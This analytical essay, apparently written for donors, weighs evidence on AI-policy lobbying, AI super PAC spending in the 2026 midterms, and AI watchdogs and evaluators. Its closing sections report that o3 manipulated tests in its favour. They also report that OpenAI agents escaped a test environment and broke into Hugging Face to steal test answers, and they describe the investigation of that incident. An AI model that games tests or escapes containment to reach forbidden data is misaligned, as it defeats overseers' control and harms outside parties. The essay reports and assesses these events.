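These are outputs, and the strongest evidence of an outcome is that three congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to their draft bills. Green-Lowe says the edits would have strengthened a safety office, kept safety officials financially independent and given new powers to agencies able to use them. None of the three bills passed. He would not name the offices because that would breach Washington's conventions, so an ordinary donor cannot check the claim.

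The other claims are weaker. The Center was the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. It did something its allies had neglected, though one endorsement may not have made the bill more likely to pass. Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom the Center had endorsed, later sent AI companies a letter that echoed its candidate questionnaire. In process tracing this is "straw in the wind" evidence, because he could have found similar wording elsewhere. Green-Lowe also credits the Center with making press coverage of AI safety groups friendlier, but Williams credits other organisations as well.

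Williams says "we don't really know" what impact the Center had. The lack of a new law is weak evidence that it had none, because even a very good group would probably have failed to get one passed. At the rate Kang estimated for energy lobbying, $2 million buys about a 1 in 125 chance of passing a law, and the Congress of 2023 and 2024 passed unusually few laws on any subject.

### The reasons funders gave

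In 2024 several donors wrote the Center six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe hired as fast as he could find suitable people, but in 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund all turned him down. So did MIRI, JueYan Zhang and the blogger Scott Alexander. By May the Center had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly one more month.

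The table separates reasons that funders put in writing from those that somebody else reported or guessed.

| Reason | Who gave it | First-hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying record and political skill too weak for a 501(c)(4) grant | Open Philanthropy | Yes, in a letter |
| Better opportunities in AI policy than donors could fund | Longview | Yes, in a letter |
| Other groups had done more to change policy | Recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes, but anonymous |
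| Political advocacy unpromising in general | A Long-Term Future Fund manager | No, reported by Green-Lowe |
| Message blurred unreliable AI with human extinction | Another manager of the same fund | No, reported by Green-Lowe |
| Hired too quickly and lost two founding members | People familiar with the funders | No, reported by Williams |
| Hostile press coverage of AI safety donors | A commenter who works in government relations | No, a guess |
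| Grantmakers' preference for research | Green-Lowe and Williams | No, an inference |

Open Philanthropy's letter is the most informative. It praised the Center's policy thinking and called its lobbying record "better than we initially thought", but doubted its "political aptitudes". It also applied the tax argument for charities, saying that the Center was best at developing policy and educating officials, which an ordinary charity could do. Green-Lowe estimated that about 40% of the Center's work was suitable for a charity. He was setting one up, but the IRS had not yet approved it when the money ran out.

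The other funders explained much less in their letters. Longview said the Center was doing good work and named no fault. Macroscopic said only that it had consulted its advisers, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection in March 2024. One of that fund's managers had worked at the Center until February 2024. According to Green-Lowe, this manager offered several times to write up his objections but never did.

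The departure of Thomas Larsen, the Center's co-founder and first chief executive, probably also counted against it. In one comment, Green-Lowe said that Larsen had found political change harder than expected, thought the Center too weak to succeed in the time available, and wanted to do research and forecasting instead. In another, he said that Larsen had lost interest "mostly for private reasons" and that funders had read too much into his departure. The first explanation should worry a donor more, because it means someone who knew the plan well had stopped believing in it. Green-Lowe agreed that the Center would most likely fail, but he thought even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe was worth the money.

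### Green-Lowe's criticism of the grantmakers

Green-Lowe argues that the decision was part of a wider mistake. He estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, which leaves good policy ideas with nobody to draft or promote them. Williams thinks the ratio is nearer five to one. He also estimates that about 2.5% of AI safety money, or $20 million a year, goes to direct lobbying and similar work. Because many grants are private, he gives a range of 1% to 15%.

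To explain the imbalance, Green-Lowe looked up the careers of the staff who handle AI safety grants at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found one person with clear experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with minor experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each person with minor experience as 15% of one, for a total of five advocacy experts. Weighting research experience in a similar way, he counted 19 researchers, almost four for every advocacy expert. He concluded that grantmakers fund research because they understand it and know the people who do it.

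The weights are arbitrary, but the finding doesn't depend on them, since the clear cases alone give 15 researchers to one advocate. The inference from staffing to bias is much weaker, because a funder that has decided for other reasons to support research will naturally hire people who can judge it, so the same figures would appear without any bias. The count also leaves out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders and any outside experts the funders consulted.

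His other complaint is that these funders don't score applications against published criteria. He used to run grant rounds for homelessness services, where a written scheme gave each programme points for results such as the number of homes it provided, so applicants could see why they had won or lost. Open Philanthropy does publish a list of six considerations for AI governance grants, but Green-Lowe thinks its letter addressed at most three of them. He never learned how many meetings or edited bills it would have expected for $2 million, and says he might have turned down the job if he had known what donors wanted.

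### Replies from grantmakers and other readers

In the comments, the head of Lightcone, a non-profit that runs a conference venue, defended Open Philanthropy's staffing. He pointed out that it had helped to found CSET, a Washington research centre, and regularly consulted people with long policy experience. Its grant teams had only about ten members, and he argued that also requiring a political career would make hiring nearly impossible. Green-Lowe replied that think-tank researchers have rarely had to persuade a politician to do anything. Another commenter said that outside advisers are a poor substitute for a colleague because they see only part of a decision. Open Philanthropy seems to have seen some need for this expertise, because by Green-Lowe's account it hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after rejecting the Center.

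Grantmakers also resisted a points system. One feared, as Teles does, that groups would work to raise their scores rather than their impact, in this case by padding their count of meetings. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could also score the quality of meetings, and could overrule the total if it explained why. But scoring the quality of a meeting requires the same political judgement he says the funders lack. He proposes measuring meetings, events, press mentions, endorsements and edits to bills, and the Center had results to show on all of them, so a scheme designed by someone who wasn't applying for funding would be fairer.

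The Long-Term Future Fund's managers rated each application from −5 to +5 and at one point funded those averaging above 2.9. As Green-Lowe says, such a score records a manager's opinion without explaining it. The fund manager who had left the Center once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of catastrophe. He later decided such estimates were too hard to get right and grantmakers had to rely on judgement.

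The most useful reply for donors was about adverse selection, the problem behind Mowshowitz's warning about groups that other funders have passed over. One commenter argued that funders often have private reasons for rejecting a group and little incentive to publish them, so outsiders should give only if they have little faith in the funders or know as much as the funders do.

The refusals are stronger evidence against the Center if the funders judged it independently. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 40% chance that a group is strong, and that funders reject 50% of strong groups and 90% of weak ones. Seven independent refusals would lower the estimate to about 1%. If all seven funders relied on the same two or three people in Washington, their refusals would count as one, and the estimate would fall only to 27%. These figures are illustrative, but the Center's funders may have relied on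 shared opinions. One Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender admitted "mainly deferring to what DC people told me", and other funders told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that the Center was a poor choice.

Green-Lowe's appeal also listed Manifund, a charity that passes on donors' money to projects, among those that had declined to fund the Center. But a Manifund representative replied that the charity had not previously spoken with the Center and would pass on at least $50,000 if donors gave that much. Dickens, who had considered the Center in 2024, thought about it overnight and gave $10,000.

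The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the Center more than once, even though its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. This is a counterexample to some commenters' suspicion that funders with stakes in AI companies were unwilling to support a group that wanted to restrain those companies. The Fund had also supported Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Open Philanthropy had supported Americans for Responsible Innovation. These grants suggest that the two funders were choosing among advocacy groups, although they may have set the standard too high.

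Williams moved towards that view while writing. He had believed that funders were generally opposed to advocacy, but people who knew them told him that the Center's own faults mattered more. He now accepts that hurried hiring put people in the wrong jobs and left the Center short of technical expertise. His admissions fit Open Philanthropy's doubts about skill reasonably well. They are also more credible because he had good reason to blame the funders.

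### Evidence that could have settled the dispute

A funder could have tested the Center's best claim in a few days by asking to see, in confidence, the three draft bills before and after the edits, along with the accompanying emails. If an office had adopted the Center's wording on a point it had not previously considered, that would have been close to proof of the Center's influence. The funder could also have called a dozen congressional staff and asked which AI groups they would turn to for help with a bill, without revealing which group was applying. Frequent mentions of the Center would have been evidence against Open Philanthropy's negative view of its political skill, while no mentions after 406 meetings would have supported that view.

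Some funders feared that weak advocates use up the attention available for AI safety. To check this, they could have compared how readily congressional offices met other safety groups before and after dealing with the Center. Williams offers one example to the contrary. Representative Bill Foster came to the Center's 2025 demonstration of AI risks and has since attended other groups' events, though he may already have been interested.

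Green-Lowe's theory of bias could also have been tested. Several former congressional staff and several researchers could have separately ranked the same ten applications with the names removed. If the former staff had consistently ranked the advocacy groups higher than the researchers did, that would have been much stronger evidence for his theory than a count of careers.

Neither side has published tests like these. The Center collected figures on its activities, and in March 2024 Green-Lowe sent one prospective donor a 15-page estimate of the micro-dooms the Center had averted. He says he would gladly have taken donors along to meetings. Open Philanthropy studied the Center's information for several months and came to think better of its lobbying, so it must have weighed some evidence, but it didn't identify that evidence in its letter. Longview says it writes numerical predictions for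 the grants it recommends. If it had shared one for a rival group, Green-Lowe would at least have known what he was competing against.

On the available evidence, Green-Lowe is right that the funders explained their decision poorly, but he has not shown that it was the wrong decision. The Center could have been a mediocre lobbying group or a promising one that had not existed long enough to prove itself.

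Green-Lowe suggests that donors who distrust the big funders hire their own analyst for about three months, which would cost around $50,000. He thinks this could make sense for someone with as little as $100,000 to give, if the analyst finds a group twice as effective. A donor with $100,000 would only break even, because half the money would go to the analyst. A donor with $400,000 would have $350,000 left to give, which would do as much good as $700,000 given without the advice.

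### After the closure

The Center for AI Policy says on its website that it laid off most of its staff but kept a small reserve for confidential reviews of federal bills and for a network of volunteer advocates. Restarting would take about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or at least $900,000. Green-Lowe later wrote that he would consider a full-time job in recruitment, and he has said he would return to AI policy if he had funding.

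The three bills the Center edited expired when the Congress considering them ended. In early 2025 the Center also submitted fifteen proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, but Williams doesn't mention them in his account of its achievements. He knew of no other advocacy group still developing a model law as ambitious as the Responsible AI Act. Before leaving, he prepared a package of the Center's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor. He planned to give part of his donations to the Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors of California's SB 53, and to save the rest for new advocacy groups.

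## What the 2026 midterm elections show about campaign giving

Campaign donors try to change who holds office, rather than persuade the politicians already there as lobbyists do. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which supporters and opponents of AI regulation both spent tens of millions of dollars. Most of the money went on primaries, in which a party's voters choose its candidate. The results are the best evidence so far of what political donations achieve in this field, though a single election cycle supports few firm conclusions.

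### The two networks

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. It has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The group planned to spend $125 million on the midterms. Its committees raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the technology critic Molly White's spending tracker.

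Public First, which favours stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to counter it and also has an arm for each party. Its parent is Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) to which Anthropic has given $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending that money on elections, so it did not pay for the campaign directly. It may still have helped indirectly by freeing other gifts for election work.

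The network's known election donors include many Anthropic employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC that shares the network's name, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Larger sums came through Public First Action, most of whose other donors are not publicly known. By the end of September, Public First Action had supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that the network's Democratic arm had raised, Transformer found.

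### Where the money went

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million for him, depending on the count. Other groups' spending brought the outside total above $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle, according to Sataua. Bores came second to Micah Lasher in June.

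After that the networks spent far less. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By a later count, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The table gives the results of the more competitive races that Sataua and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, singled out. Some of the spending was on candidates' primaries.

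| Race | Network and candidate | Spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $5.2 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won |
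| Florida, 25th district | Public First, for Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, for Rhett Marques (Republican) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Won |

### Why win rates mislead

Both networks had much better records than this. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

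A super PAC can get a record like that without influencing anyone. Suppose it backs 45 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and five who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect about 93% of its candidates to win.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and the model for Leading the Future, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated its races by how competitive they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, about what tossing a coin would produce.

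A fairer test adds up the candidates' chances of winning, as forecast before the super PAC spent any money, and compares the total with its actual wins. White's tracker uses ratings from late October, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*, which would already reflect any effect of money spent in the spring.

Spending on a safe seat can still be worthwhile. If the seat is open, the winner of the dominant party's primary will almost certainly go to Congress, so that primary may be the best place to spend. A gift to a sure winner can also buy goodwill. Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the industry may only want "a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill.

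A candidate can win the primary for a safe seat and still lose the general election. Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of the three Republican primaries it entered in Texas and North Carolina, and its candidates won all three in March. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) said this all but guaranteed three new friendly lawmakers. But Buckhout, the North Carolina winner, lost in November.

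### Field experiments on persuasion

Campaigns try to get their supporters to vote and to change other people's minds. The evidence on whether they change minds in general elections is discouraging. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own in which a canvassing organisation visited voters at home. They concluded that the best estimate of campaign contact's effect on people's choice of candidate is zero.

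Counter-campaigning by opponents can't explain this result, because the experimenters chose at random which people to contact and a rival campaign would not have known whom to target. Kalla and Broockman think most voters follow their party and, by the last weeks of a campaign, have already heard whatever might change their minds. Contact many months earlier often shifted opinions, but the effect faded before election day.

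Primaries are different because every candidate belongs to the same party, so voters can't use the party label to choose. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and in ballot measures. This supports the networks' decision to spend early in the year, since $1 million is likely to move more votes in a contested primary than in a close November race.

Most of the study's evidence concerns mail, phone calls and home visits, while super PACs rely heavily on advertising. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for the effect of television and online advertisements was also zero, but they had less evidence for it. They also did not measure the effect of changing a candidate's positions or the news coverage, which a large super PAC might do even if its advertisements persuade no one.

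Their results also cast doubt on the bonus for early giving in Eric Neyman's estimate for Bores. Early money can pay for staff and volunteers who are still useful on election day, but the effect of early advertisements may have worn off by then.

### Whether the industry defeated Bores

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to stop Bores and he lost, but the evidence that the industry's money decided the result is weak. Lasher was already the early favourite, and Public First spent at least one and a half times as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Bores might have done better without the attacks, but he would also have had less money behind him.

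Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate its critic's defeat. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who took this silence as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible. Most groups are quick to claim credit, so the silence counts as evidence against the network having influenced the result. But by June, boasting about beating a critic would also have been bad publicity, which weakens Calvin's inference.

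The result also changed less than either side had paid for because, as Stan reports, Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers wanted to be able to say they had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Bores lost, but his backers may still have gained a vote for AI safety in Lasher.

The industry may have wanted to frighten other politicians more than to defeat Bores. All of its spending against candidates went on him, which fits an attempt to make an example of him. A state legislator thinking of writing a bill like the RAISE Act might notice that Bores's bill brought $8.2 million of attacks, whether or not they caused his defeat, but would also notice that it brought him at least $13 million of support.

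The race offers some evidence on how much political spending provokes opponents, where Michael Dickens had found none. If all of Public First's money was a response to the industry's attacks, each dollar the industry spent prompted $1.60 to $1.80 of opposing spending. The true figure is lower, since Public First would probably have helped the sponsor of the RAISE Act anyway. Still, Neyman's 10% discount for provoking the other side looks much too small for a race this prominent.

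It also shows the danger of applying an estimate for small gifts to very large ones. At the $300 a vote that Neyman assumed, $15 million would have won 50,000 votes, roughly as many as Jerrold Nadler received when he won the same primary in 2022. The first $100,000 may have been good value, but the last few million probably achieved very little.

### Whether a backlash made the industry retreat

Sledge argues that the New York primary and public anger about AI drove the networks out of competitive races. The drop in spending may have another explanation. Money persuades best in primaries, and a network that wants allies in both parties has reason to avoid the races that decide which party controls Congress.

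But Leading the Future seems to have planned to spend more. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the biggest spending might be still to come. The network still had $34 million in late October and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This makes a retreat likely, although the leftover money can pay for attacks in 2028.

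It is less clear that the spending itself turned voters against the industry. Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that most of the advertisements did not mention AI, so they could hardly have drawn attention to it. In the Illinois primaries they promised to fight President Trump instead, according to a March Fortune article (2026), though the source of the money became an issue anyway.

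Annie Andrews, who won the South Carolina Senate race, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". An advertisement in North Carolina attacked Buckhout for her super PAC support, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and governors' races with paid messages about holding technology companies to account, whereas it found that Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and published the report to urge Democrats to keep using this message, so its claim that the message works needs evidence from other sources.

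The messages Tech Oversight found were mostly about data centres, the cost of living and corruption. On the same day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. People can object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills without having a view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A donor who wants safety laws shouldn't assume that these voters want them too.

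The super PACs probably made existing anger about data centres and jobs more useful to their opponents by giving candidates a named villain. That anger had other causes and would have grown without the super PACs.

### How much of November was a national swing

Democrats won control of Congress, and the results in the table fit a general swing against Republicans better than a vote about AI. The Republican lost in six of the seven races, whichever network was involved. Singer and Marques lost despite support from the side that wants more regulation. Moskowitz, a Democrat, won with the industry's help.

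Donors with no interest in AI also fared badly. Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, according to Gioino's *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (2026), and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat even though Fairshake's network spent $64 million to keep him out. Allies of Turning Point USA, a conservative group whose candidates did badly, blamed the unpopular war with Iran. They pointed out that many Republicans without the group's backing had lost by similar margins, according to Political Wire's *Turning Point USA Bet On the Midterms and Lost* (2026).

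They have an obvious motive for saying so, but that is the right comparison. If Republicans with AI money did three points worse than similar Republicans without it, the money may have hurt them, but if both groups did equally badly, it made no visible difference. No such comparison has appeared for the AI networks, and with so few competitive races, it could detect only a large effect.

Kalla and Broockman do describe one way the money could have lost votes. They found that campaigns can sometimes persuade carefully chosen voters in a general election by telling them that the opponent holds an unusually unpopular position. Andrews's attacks on data centres may have worked this way, but nobody ran an experiment to find out.

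A swing against the president's party seems to account for most of the losses, so the South Carolina result is poor evidence that AI money hurts the candidates it supports. Leading the Future's wins in the spring were also poor evidence that the group was powerful.

### Gifts to campaigns compared with gifts to super PACs

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to candidates. Anthropic employees had made 302 such gifts, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Transformer's earlier figure of $401,250 covered only four politicians. OpenAI employees had made 162 gifts worth more than $300,000.

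Bores received $186,000 from Anthropic's staff, after online posts urged AI safety supporters to give to him, and Scott Wiener received more than $110,000. Staff at Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, also gave to both men. OpenAI's largest employee donors gave heavily to Bores and groups backing him while the company's president was paying for the campaign against him, according to Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*.

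A dollar of hard money is usually worth more to a candidate than a dollar spent by a super PAC. The campaign can use it to hire organisers, hold events or answer an attack the same day. A super PAC isn't allowed to coordinate with the candidate, so it has to guess what would help, and it has its own salaries to pay. Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that outside groups can also hurt a candidate by making mistakes the candidate can't prevent.

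Campaigns also pay less than super PACs for airtime. Federal law requires television and radio stations to charge candidates their lowest rate for a given slot in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. Super PACs pay whatever the station charges. If they pay three times as much, a $3,500 gift to the campaign buys as much airtime as $10,500 given to a super PAC. The discount doesn't cover online advertisements or leaflets, so it is worth less to a campaign that relies on those.

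The main drawback of hard money is the cap of $3,500 per election, which was also the median gift from Anthropic's staff. A donor could give Bores $7,000, but his campaign could spend only half of it on the primary. If a candidate loses the primary, the campaign must return the half meant for the general election or get the donor's permission to use it differently.

Both kinds of gift are public. FEC records name donors' employers, so Transformer could add up the gifts from each company. An opponent can use that total in an attack, but a list of engineers who gave $3,500 each attracts less attention than a super PAC with $15 million. Bores's opponents, for example, used Public First's support to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires.

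Transformer's suggestion that hard money could be AI safety's "secret weapon" nevertheless looks too hopeful for a race like this one. The $186,000 was less than 1.5% of what Public First spent on Bores. Even if each dollar had three times the effect of a super PAC dollar, the total would have equalled only about 4% of the super PAC's effort. A capped gift is likely to matter more in a contested primary where neither network is spending. Money given to support a single candidate beyond the cap buys less, and it may buy almost nothing in a race already full of advertisements.

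### What votes in Congress could reveal

Donors gave this money to change laws, so the votes of the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will be better evidence of its effect than the election results. The most useful vote would be one on whether a federal AI law should override state laws, since that is Leading the Future's main goal.

Counting how the network's candidates vote would show little about the effect of its money, because the network chose people who seemed likely to agree with it. A better comparison would match each funded member with an unfunded member of the same party, from a similar district, who had said similar things about AI before the funding began. If the funded members then voted the industry's way more often, the money might be the reason.

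The sample is too small to detect a modest effect. With 40 funded members and 40 matched ones who split about evenly, the groups would have to differ by about 22 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. An effect half that size could still decide a close vote. Changes of position would be stronger evidence, particularly if a member stopped supporting state AI laws after the network spent money in the member's district.

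Some of the influence may never appear in a recorded vote. If the industry's spending has won it allies who can block bills, the evidence would be a safety bill that had enough support to pass but never left committee. A donor could check whether the network had helped the committee's chair or other senior members. Bills that lawmakers never introduce because they fear Bores's fate would be even harder to trace.

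Lasher's record will help to show how much the New York result mattered. If he sponsors strong AI bills and persuades colleagues to join him, the industry will have gained very little from replacing Bores. If he only votes for such bills, Public First's donors will have lost what they were paying for, a member of Congress who would make AI his main subject.

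## Judging and protecting a watchdog

A lobbyist succeeds only if politicians act, and politicians usually have several reasons for acting. A watchdog's product is a published finding, so a donor can judge much of its work without guessing at anyone's motives. If a group reports that a company broke a promise, the donor can look up the promise and see whether the company kept it. It is harder to tell whether the finding made any difference. Five questions cover both parts:

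1. Were the findings right?
2. Did the company correct something?
3. Did a regulator, court or journalist act on them?
4. Would anyone else have found the same thing, and how much later?
5. Does the group criticise every company by the same standard?

### Watchdogs that use public information

The Midas Project tracks AI companies' promises and policies. In 2025 its founder, Tyler Johnston, was also its only employee, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. That year the group published the OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on OpenAI's change from a little-known non-profit into a large business. It also organised an open letter, signed by more than 10,000 people, asking the company to explain its restructuring.

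The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website AI Lab Watch in 2024 to score the leading developers on what they do to prevent catastrophes. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation and nuclear power, according to the 2026 newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

The OpenAI Files are easy to check because they mostly gather earlier journalism, legal documents and statements by former staff. A donor could pick claims at random and trace each one to its source. Ten claims may be too few, because a report with errors in a quarter of its claims would still have about a one in eighteen chance of showing none in the sample. If the donor checked thirty claims and all were correct, an error rate above 10% would be unlikely.

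Scores are harder to check, because someone has to decide how much each criterion counts. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and xAI 18%. A small change in the weights could reverse the order of the first two, but probably couldn't lift xAI above them. Donors should therefore pay more attention to the reasons behind a rating than to who came first.

The Midas Project has the clearest example of a company doing what a watchdog wanted. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for publishing a final safety framework. *TechCrunch* reported the lapse, and xAI published the framework in August. But xAI had already promised the framework and might have published it eventually even if nobody had criticised the delay. The deadline was also public, so another group or a reporter could have noticed that xAI had missed it, perhaps a few weeks later.

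The effect of the OpenAI Files is harder to trace. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on conditions meant to protect its non-profit mission. Before the Files appeared, a coalition of Californian charities was already pressing for such protections and both offices were examining the plan. The Files may have helped by gathering scattered evidence, but the conditions are weak evidence that they did.

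In February 2026 The Midas Project made a later and potentially more important accusation. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's AI safety law, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. A ruling against OpenAI would have been a strong result for a very small group. Even without a ruling, the complaint showed that a company could defend itself by saying its own rules were vague.

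SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 in October 2024, after Anthropic replaced some precise commitments in its safety policy with looser ones. Journalists covered the ratings, but Anthropic did not restore the old wording. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts three downgrades, but the three scores it lists (2.2, 1.9 and "the equivalent of 1.7") show only two. The last downgrade followed a change of scale, so the new method may explain part of it.

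Stein-Perlman's main contribution was probably his reading of companies' safety reports. In 2025 he argued that most of the reports did not explain how their test results supported the claim that a model lacked dangerous abilities. Few people outside the companies had read the reports closely enough to notice. It is hard to point to a company that changed its practice because of AI Lab Watch, so a donor would need to ask company safety staff whether they used it.

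The Midas Project criticises OpenAI most often, but it has also criticised xAI, which is run by OpenAI's chief opponent, Elon Musk. That is some evidence that it treats companies equally. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first and has ties to the company, including an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. The downgrades suggest that it isn't simply favouring Anthropic, and the ranking may be fair, since AI Lab Watch also put Anthropic first. SaferAI could test this by removing the names from several companies' policies and asking outsiders to score them again.

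Of the three, The Midas Project has the best evidence of impact, though none of it is conclusive. It also cost very little to run.

### Evaluators that need a company's permission

Public documents don't show what an unreleased model can do, and METR can test such a model only if its developer grants access. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it does receive free tokens, the units in which these companies measure and sell the use of their models. It uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

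This dependence could weaken findings. The company can choose a narrow question, allow too little time or withhold the model that matters. Evaluators may also soften their conclusions because they want to be invited back, and donors are unlikely to notice what was left out.

A reassuring report is therefore weaker evidence than a critical one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious problem. An evaluator would find the problem 70% of the time and report it plainly in 95% of those cases. A clean report then lowers the chance of a problem to 25%. If the evaluator would report only 60% of the problems it found, a clean report would lower the chance only to 37%. If it would report every problem it found, but had so little access that it found only 30% of them, the chance would be 41% after a clean report. This is why an evaluator might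 reasonably accept some dependence in return for much better access.

METR has publicly criticised companies that gave it access several times. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's public complaint about how little time it had to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. METR also reported o3's tendency to manipulate tests in its own favour. In 2026 METR documented dozens of incidents of AI agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR can also examine some models without permission once they are public, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two such evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

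The blogger SE Gyges takes a much harsher view in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, that METR's free tokens are worth millions of dollars, and that its roughly 35 employees are far too few. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

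The points about revocable access and staff numbers are strong. The argument about money is weaker, partly because it relies on a $10 million grant to METR from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits he can't prove it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best test of what access allows followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited METR and the research group Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

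OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice when the first data proved inadequate. The investigation still covered only one week of the agents' activity. OpenAI had cut off access to the main model involved, even for its own staff, so the researchers could not question it. The three researchers had too much material to read, so they used another OpenAI model to analyse it. They warned that this model tended to describe the agents' behaviour too favourably. OpenAI covered the full cost of the analysis, which used about $400,000 of tokens at list prices.

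Even so, the report embarrassed the company by revealing the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. It also disclosed these limits, so readers could discount its conclusions. Nobody outside OpenAI could have produced the report without access. METR and Redwood therefore do better than any group that works from public documents when judged on whether anyone else would have found the same thing.

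More worryingly, OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the investigators' technical contact. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information more than once and that their conduct went beyond work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment. Whatever the true reason, employees who saw a colleague lose his job may be less candid with the next investigators.

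Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR. But on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. METR had just helped publish an unflattering report, so the agreement is some evidence against the fear that criticism ends access.

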